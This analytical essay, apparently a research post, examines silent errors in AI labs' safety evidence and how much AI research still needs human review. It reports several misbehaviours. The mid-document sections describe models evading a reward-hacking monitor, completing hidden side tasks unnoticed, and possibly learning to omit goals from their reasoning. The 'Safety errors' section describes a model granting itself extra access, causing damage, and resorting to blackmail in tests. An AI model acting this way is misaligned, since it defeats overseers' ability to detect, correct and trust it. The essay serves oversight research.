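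OpenAI made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that AI graders had seen models' reasoning during part of the training of several recent models. This happened in 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI discovered the mistake when it built an automated system to detect such exposure and ran it on past training runs.

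OpenAI then checked whether the exposure had done damage. It found that graders seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on their scores, and that a general measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant. It also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the exposure and got the same result on that measure. This rules out a large effect, and Redwood Research considers most of its initial concern answered.

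A small effect could still matter. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in one of every thousand exposed episodes, and the grader lowers its score each time. That would affect about 15 episodes in every million. (The published review gives a figure ten times as high because of an arithmetic error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, and the general measure would hardly change. Redwood Research estimates about a 3% chance that training suppressed something of this kind. It could not publish a tighter bound on the risk because OpenAI keeps the total amount of training secret for commercial reasons.

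### How much checking would have been enough

To find the 8% error, Redwood Research estimates, a person would have needed only a few hours to read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. The chance of success depends on how common the exposure is:

| Error | Share exposed | Chance that 100 random samples include a case | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's error across three models | 8% | More than 99.9% | 36 |
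| OpenAI's error in GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Anthropic's smaller error in Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.01% | Less than 1% | About 30,000 or more |

These figures hold only if the reader knows the reasoning should not be there. For Opus 4, there was no clear rule against it, so even a careful reader might have seen the reasoning without suspecting an error.

A program can test for all three errors, including the one too rare to find by sampling by hand, by changing only the reasoning in a recorded episode and checking whether the score changes. The errors went unnoticed, even though checking for them is a well-defined task, because nobody had decided that the check was worth running. Redwood Research estimates that a fairly reliable process for catching tasks with such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. Automating the check would not reduce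 safety, as long as a person first decides what it should look for.

The consequences of missing the error are harder to state. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's risk assessment relied little on the model's reasoning revealing its intentions. But Anthropic took some reassurance from evidence that Mythos Preview was bad at keeping secrets. In one test, a model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. In attempts with long written reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is also far more capable than its predecessors, so we can't conclude that the exposure caused the rise.

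The damage could also spread, because Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes train new models on text written by older ones. A later model could inherit a tendency to leave things out even if its own training applied no reward to its reasoning. In the cost model, this inheritance raises the loss from a silent failure with each new generation.

### Wrong results and a missing safeguard

A published safety result can also be wrong. The system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, gave incorrect figures for "Claude Code Impossible Tasks", an evaluation of whether a model cheats when it cannot solve a coding problem honestly. Anthropic published the correct figures on 5 August, in a document about the next model, and corrected the original card on 2 September, according to the card's list of changes (Anthropic, 2025). Anyone who relied on the card had the wrong figures for more than two months.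 Comparing a new model with an old one often means going back to the old results, which may be how this error came to light. If so, reusing the results served as a check after publication, but only once the original model had been in use for some time.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports another error, which left the filters off for eleven months. A setting meant for internal testing had turned off both the blocking of dangerous exchanges and the record of exchanges that the filters would have flagged. Anyone monitoring that record would have seen no alarms, just as if the filters were working and nobody was misusing the model. Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the filters were off.

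If somebody had tested the filter every week with a harmless message it was supposed to flag, the message's absence from the record would have revealed the problem within days. The test could run automatically, with a person stepping in only when an expected alarm didn't arrive.

### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic's risk reports combine such evidence into overall judgements, and outside reviewers have tested some of them. The February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research in any field. In its May review, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

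Much of the problem was a survey about how staff used the model. It had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and earlier research by METR had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. The argument also omitted the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it, and that this speedup could contribute to a catastrophe too.

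The report's conclusion was still probably right. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but more evidence had arrived since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated such a field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, updated to cover Anthropic's planned revisions, still found the support for the conclusion inadequate.

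The cost model leaves out this kind of error. A bad argument for a true conclusion causes no immediate loss, so no downstream filter will expose it. But a company that accepts such arguments has no protection when the conclusion is false. METR's reviewers found the miscounted answer and the gap in the reasoning by reading closely, which a person approving work in a hurry doesn't do.

Reviewers' findings also depend on what they are allowed to see. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed part of the August report for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of it (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, but did neither.

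METR had much more access for its November review of the section on automated research, including the private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. It found that the public and private versions described the speed-up from AI differently. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of the August report called the speed-up significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording may have been literally accurate, but it left out how close Anthropic was to a threshold in its own rules, which only a reviewer who could compare the two versions would have noticed.

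None of these reviews delayed a model's release. METR published its May review after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, and its November review concerned models that existed on 15 July, almost four months earlier. Like any check made after the event, these reviews are weaker when models change quickly. In principle, a stronger check is available, because Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of a risk report. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not done so for the August report.

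Anthropic has also tried an AI reviewer at this stage, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. An AI reviewer could easily have caught the miscounted survey answer. It is less suited to the central question, because if Claude were hiding something from its developers, it might also leave that out of its review.

### Loud and quiet errors in capabilities work

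The most visible capabilities errors cause crashes. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took about two hours and would normally take two or three days.

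The fault in the upgrade became apparent without human review. A check beforehand might have saved some computing time, but the error could not have gone unnoticed for long even without one. AI also sped up the repair, which further reduced the loss. In the cost model, that weakens the case for reviewing upgrades in advance.

Training tasks can be faulty without causing a crash. If a task's scoring program accepts a shortcut, the model learns the shortcut and its training score rises, which hides the fault. Anthropic found and fixed many faulty tasks before training Mythos Preview, but it missed others and has not measured how well the screening works.

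A monitor that reads training episodes provides a second check. In a test on realistic shortcuts, it detected about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. The shortcuts it missed included doing only the graded part of a task and stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it. A capabilities team has good reason to want these caught, since customers do not want a model that has learned to sound sure when it is wrong.

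Anthropic also let Mythos Preview rewrite episodes to avoid detection. With up to ten rounds of attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the tested shortcuts below the alarm threshold. Anthropic regards this test as unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against the monitor. The exposed reasoning shows, however, that a company can train against a source of evidence by accident.

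A capabilities error stayed hidden for longer in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Developers screened its problems by hand before its launch in 2024, and AI companies used it to compare their models until February 2026, when OpenAI recommended abandoning it because of contamination. The initial screening could not prevent the problems from later leaking into training data. During that time, a team might have chosen the wrong model or training change without noticing, because nothing would have crashed.

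Some human checkpoints in capabilities work have returned. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused higher-risk training tasks on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a new automated monitor. Most training has resumed, but some high-risk tasks must wait for a person to review them. This checkpoint is chosen, because the tasks had been producing usable training without it. It delays capabilities work for the sake of safety.

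### Safety errors that showed themselves

Safety errors can also become visible in use. Anthropic's staff discovered the most worrying behaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview while using the model for complex work. The company's safety tests had not revealed it. The model sometimes worked around obstacles by giving itself more access, or caused damage while cleaning up. Anthropic admits that it did not know the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. It then added training tasks that penalised such behaviour, and says that faulty tasks may have contributed to it.

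In this case, using Mythos Preview exposed a safety problem, much as the crash exposed the faulty upgrade, and the company could try again. The argument that iteration cannot correct safety errors applies to models that could do irreversible harm the first time something goes wrong. Mythos Preview apparently could not, so this case supports relying on feedback from use only for models about as capable as Mythos Preview.

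Even a visible safety error can take far longer to fix than a crash. Anthropic took several months to develop fixes for a group of behaviours in which models resorted to blackmail in tests. Training the model on the test it had failed would have been quickest, but a good score would then have shown only that the model had learned that test.

To avoid this, Anthropic keeps three sets of material apart. When monitoring or an audit reveals a problem, researchers build a small separate test that recreates it and use that test to compare remedies. The training data for the remedy come from a third source, and researchers do not use the original monitoring or audits to choose or train it. For subtler problems, they also try to find the cause before training anything. Much of the extra time therefore goes into keeping the evidence usable, which a capabilities team fixing a crash does not have to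 do.

In these cases, errors came to light quickly when they changed something people were using, such as a training job or the behaviour of an agent at work. They lasted for months when they changed only the evidence, whether a benchmark score, a monitor's record or a model's written reasoning. Safety research is more exposed to these longer-lasting errors because it mostly produces evidence. But they also occur in capabilities work. The faulty reward code was part of ordinary training, and the people who wrote it had no reason to notice a mistake that did not stop the model from learning.

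### Cases that never become known

These cases cannot show how common silent failures are, because each of them was eventually found. One recorded error lasted for three models, and others that have lasted longer may still be undetected. The known durations therefore probably understate how long such errors last, and an organisation with no known cases may just have done less checking.

Companies also choose what to disclose. Anthropic appears in most of these cases partly because it publishes long risk reports and admits mistakes in them, so the number of its known errors isn't evidence that it makes more than its competitors. The crash appeared in an article about how much Claude can do, where an upgrade that took three weeks to repair would have been a poor example. Redactions further limit what is public, since METR could describe some of the evidence behind its conclusions only in general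 terms.

A company could estimate how many errors it has missed by having two groups check the same work independently. Suppose one group finds ten errors, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The standard estimate of the total is 10 × 8 / 4, or 20. The groups found 14 different errors between them, so an estimated six remain. If the two groups tend to miss the same errors, as AI reviewers do, the true total is higher.

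## Surveys and forecasts of how much work still needs people

Company records and error reports show what happened after review changed, but not how much of researchers' time the work still needs. Several groups have asked researchers about their own speed or built models to estimate it. Most of their figures describe how much faster people work with AI, and those figures reflect human checkpoints only as time that AI did not save.

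### Anthropic's poll and what "four times" means

In March 2026, 130 Anthropic researchers estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was a fourfold gain. By Amdahl's law, a fourfold speed-up requires that the work AI doesn't speed up took at most a quarter of the original time. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the biases in such estimates.

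Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure far lower, with low confidence, at about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It also suggests that Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in detail would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Part of the disagreement is about what "productivity" means. A company would gain much more if everyone did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, than if it had four times as many employees, because some work has to happen in order. A respondent might also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which counts tasks that were only worth doing because AI made them quick. When Anthropic first reported the result, it didn't publish the question or how long people had spent answering it. It has since described the method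 in more detail, and asking about projects that people would have worked on anyway excludes some of those extra tasks.

METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but on three measures of the value of their work, the median reported gain ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who know its research on how people overestimate these gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may be unusual.

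In a survey for its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked 16 staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. This was closer to asking whether people were still necessary. The lowest answer option covered every probability below 50%, so the results couldn't distinguish 1% from 49%. As METR pointed out, Anthropic also told respondents that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold. Anthropic then followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think that these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but following up with everyone or no one would have been more neutral.

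### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa of METR avoided self-reports in a July 2026 note, and started from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge. How much faster their research goes depends on how much of their time coding used to take and how well extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else. If β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and M is the increase in code, the simplest standard model gives a speed-up of

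U = M^β

With β = 0.5 and M = 8, researchers are 2.83 times as productive, even if AI doesn't help with the rest of their work.

This model assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work. Economists measure it with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At high values, more of one can largely replace the other. If AI makes coding g times as fast, the general formulas are

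U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Kwa set M to 8 and solved for the rest:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Required speed-up of coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up of researchers (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

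The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time elsewhere, so coding must have become enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much code, and that speed-up frees many hours. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time on it, and a modest speed-up explains the same output.

The top row shows the case where non-coding work is a strict bottleneck. Even if coding took no time, researchers who used to spend half their time on it could only double their other work, so they could use only twice as much code. Kwa concludes that the eightfold rise rules this case out, but that follows only if the extra lines are useful. If three-quarters of the new code went into dashboards that nobody needed, useful code would only have doubled, and a strict bottleneck would still be possible.

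A rule that people must spend as long reviewing each line as they did before AI would create this kind of bottleneck. If review used to take a fifth of everyone's time, the amount of code could rise at most fivefold before people did nothing but review. Kwa's model has no such rule and assumes researchers can divide their time however they like. It therefore describes the speed-up under whatever review the company required, and can't show how much faster research would be under a different policy.

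The result is more sensitive to β, which Kwa sets at a half because that is roughly the median of what people consider reasonable. The simple model gives a speed-up of exactly 2 if coding takes a third of researchers' time, and 4.3 if it takes 70%.

AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the uncertainty was large. When Kwa corrected for this and also assumed that AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, the resulting speed-up was between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

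To compare these estimates with the pace of AI progress, Redwood Research assumes that research progress grows with the speed of researchers to the power of 0.55, and that better algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress. The rest comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Applying that rule to all three estimates gives:

| Estimate | Speed-up of researchers | Most of the original work that AI can have left untouched | Speed-up of AI progress |
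|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's poll | 4 | 25% | 1.8 |
| Kwa | 2.5 | 40% | 1.4 |
| Redwood Research | 1.55 | 65% | 1.2 |

The top row best fits METR's later assessment of Anthropic, which implies that AI alone had raised the pace about 1.8 times by October. But Anthropic had newer models by then, and Redwood Research considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The third column is also only an upper limit, and human review is just one part of it.

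### Which research areas speed up first

None of these estimates separates safety research from capabilities research, but Jan Wehner has forecast the order in which AI will speed up ten areas, five of each kind, tenfold. Wehner scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors and took a weighted average. The heaviest weights (2.5 each) went to the quality of feedback and to whether labour rather than computing power limits progress. The other weights were 1.5 for how far the work is routine engineering rather than insight, 1.0 for how short the tasks are, 0.5 for companies' financial incentive, 0.4 for the risk that a scheming AI would sabotage the work, and 0.2 for the available training data. The scores combine Wehner's judgement with ratings by three AI models.

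| Research area | Kind | Feedback quality | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that turns models into agents | Capabilities | 7.5 | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and use | Capabilities | 9.1 | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.0 | 6.22 |
| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 7.4 | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.6 | 5.93 |
| AI control (limiting harm from untrusted models) | Safety | 4.4 | 5.78 |
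| Interpretability (how models work inside) | Safety | 3.9 | 5.53 |
| Pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | 7.5 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 3.9 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 4.04 |

Capabilities research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21. Nearly all of that gap comes from feedback quality. Without that factor, the averages would be 6.02 and 5.94, because safety research needs less computing power and so benefits more from extra AI labour. The forecast therefore depends on the same claim as the argument about downstream filters.

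Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and warns that it depends heavily on uncertain weights. The forecast gives no dates, and better models might speed up all ten areas at nearly the same time. One critic expected capabilities research to lose some of its advantage as models improve, because measuring whether an AI is good at month-long tasks may take months, while many safety experiments can still use short tasks. Wehner agreed that this could matter, and the critic came to think it belonged under feedback quality rather than task length.

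Wehner left human bottlenecks out of the model, so the forecast doesn't treat review as either a fixed requirement or a policy. That omission matters a great deal at a tenfold speed-up. If people insist on doing checks that took 15% of the original time, an area can't go more than about 6.7 times faster, however well it scores. A reader suggested adding a factor for whether an area benefits from many mediocre results or needs a few excellent ones, which comes closer to the distinction between necessary and chosen checkpoints. Control researchers, for example, can use a large number of simulated attacks even if most would fool only an amateur. Wehner agreed that this mattered but didn't add it to the scores.

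*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) sorts alignment work by the kind of thinking it requires. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. Africa also expected AI to make turning a vague worry into a precise question perhaps twice as fast, with no larger change for 18 months. Deciding which directions matter would be automated last. On this view, human judgement about research questions is necessary until at least September 2027.

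Parts of that forecast quickly became outdated. Africa tentatively expected mathematical work to lag behind experiments by 6 to 12 months. At the time, the best model scored 37.5% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared that tier saturated in September. Africa had said that sudden jumps were possible, and that better ways of checking alignment claims were the advance most likely to speed up the work that still needs judgement.

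### The slowest step in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI research speeds up to 5 times the human pace with a superhuman coder, 25 times with a superhuman AI researcher, then 250 and eventually 2,000 times. A critic argued that these figures underestimate how much the slowest step limits progress. In the critic's example, AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them and somewhat better at 40, but no help with the other ten, people still have to do at least 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times faster.

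Defenders of the scenario replied that its milestones already require AI to do those ten activities. A superhuman AI researcher, by definition, can do the whole job of the best human researcher, including any step that would otherwise hold up the rest. It also works about 30 times faster. Even if it did the ten activities no better than a person, that speed would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000.

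The reply answers the arithmetic objection, and the critic accepted it. But someone still has to build an AI that is good at the ten activities, so the difficulty comes earlier. The critic doubted that people could get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher in 1.5 to 10 years of unaided work, as the scenario supposed. Until they do, running many fast copies may not help, because a thousand agents that choose experiments badly are useful only if something can pick out the few good choices.

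The definition also covers only what AI can do. A company might have an AI that judges safety evidence better than any person and still require a person to approve each assessment. If those approvals made up 1% of the original work, the limit would still be 100. The defenders' reply therefore applies only to checkpoints that exist because AI isn't good enough, because chosen ones stay until somebody decides to drop them.

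### What researchers expect to hand over

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. Fifteen distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

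Two participants described how the need for human work might end. One, at a leading AI company, thought human time would stop being a constraint once models could evaluate their own answers. If so, the human checkpoint is necessary only until then. The other, a professor, expected people to become the bottleneck in the last stage and "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Removing them would be a choice, which companies could make before the models are ready.

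The interviewers asked participants what they expected AI to do, not what they would be willing to stop checking. Field and colleagues cite two earlier interview studies, with eight and five participants, that also focused on bottlenecks and forecasts.

Records of what people delegate to AI are more recent. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports 769 task records from 56 members of the team behind the AI model of that name. They used AI in 96.5% of the tasks for which they gave a clear answer, mostly to run experiments, fix failures, prepare data and report progress. They seldom delegated deciding what to study. In a group of 22, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11 to 28.5 in four weeks. People were therefore stepping in less often for the same amount of agent activity, but the ratio doesn't show whether they had stopped checking or were checking larger pieces of work.

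Another model's developers rated AI's autonomy on 11 tasks in *ZGCM-1* (2026). At level 2, people specify the procedure and handle exceptions. At level 3, AI manages routine work but people approve consequential decisions. At level 4, AI works independently towards goals that people set.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 4 | Experimentation and monitoring; deployment engineering |
| 3 | The seven remaining tasks |
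| 2 | Designing the model's architecture; designing its learning algorithms |

Level 3 is defined by a need for human approval, but a reader can't tell from the rating whether the work would fail without that approval or the team simply wanted to keep it. A cautious team and a reckless one with identical agents could report different levels.

Some human intervention clearly remains necessary for now. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that some staff at leading companies delegate all their coding to AI, yet GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. When an agent is stuck on such a task, a company can't get a result just by accepting more errors.

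### Measurements that could tell the difference

No one appears to have surveyed researchers directly about which of their checks they could drop and still get usable results. METR came closest when it asked its 349 survey respondents what they permit AI to do and how they review its work, but it has not analysed those answers.

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Several would measure how much human time remains without explaining why it remains. Time-tracking software could show that researchers spend 30% of the week reviewing AI output, and a staff survey could show whether safety teams gain less from AI than other teams. A list of permissions would show where company policy requires approval. Those approvals may be chosen checkpoints, but a company may also require approval at a step where the work would fail without it. They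 also warn that written permissions may not match practice.

Two of the metrics could separate necessary from chosen human time if a company designed them for that purpose. One compares people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together on the same tasks. If the person in the combined team only approves or rejects the AI's work, the difference between that team's results and the AI's results alone shows what the checkpoint contributes. If the person also helps write code or suggests ideas, the comparison can't isolate the value of review.

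The other metric is the share of AI-made outputs with defects, broken down by how much review each received. Companies could easily misread this metric because reviewers tend to spend longest on risky work. Heavily reviewed outputs might therefore contain more defects than outputs nobody read, even if review prevented many errors. Assigning the level of review at random would solve this problem.

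A lab could test whether human review is necessary by randomly assigning 400 similar analyses, half to review and half to none, and having independent experts examine them all. If 95% of the reviewed analyses and 85% of the others are fit for use, the checkpoint is chosen, and the lab spends reviewers' time to prevent ten bad analyses in every hundred. If almost none of the unreviewed analyses are fit for use, the checkpoint is necessary, at least with those agents. The lab would have to define "fit for use" beforehand, because an analysis good enough to suggest the next experiment may be useless in an overall safety assessment.

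The experts also have to find the errors. Chan and colleagues note that people may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and that defects may be discovered only long after publication. An experiment in safety research that counted only the errors found within a month could therefore make review look nearly useless. A lab would need to examine the work much more slowly and carefully than its ordinary reviewers do, and perhaps plant some errors to test the experts.

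The less informative measurements take less effort, which may be why companies start with them. Chan and colleagues list staff surveys, time tracking and permission lists among the easier places to begin. They expect comparing human and AI teams to take significantly more effort than surveys, and studying defects to take the most effort of the metrics they recommend for oversight. A survey could still help to choose which checkpoints to test. It would need to ask about one checkpoint at a time, and let respondents distinguish between a result they couldn't use, a result with more errors, and a good result for which nobody would be accountable.
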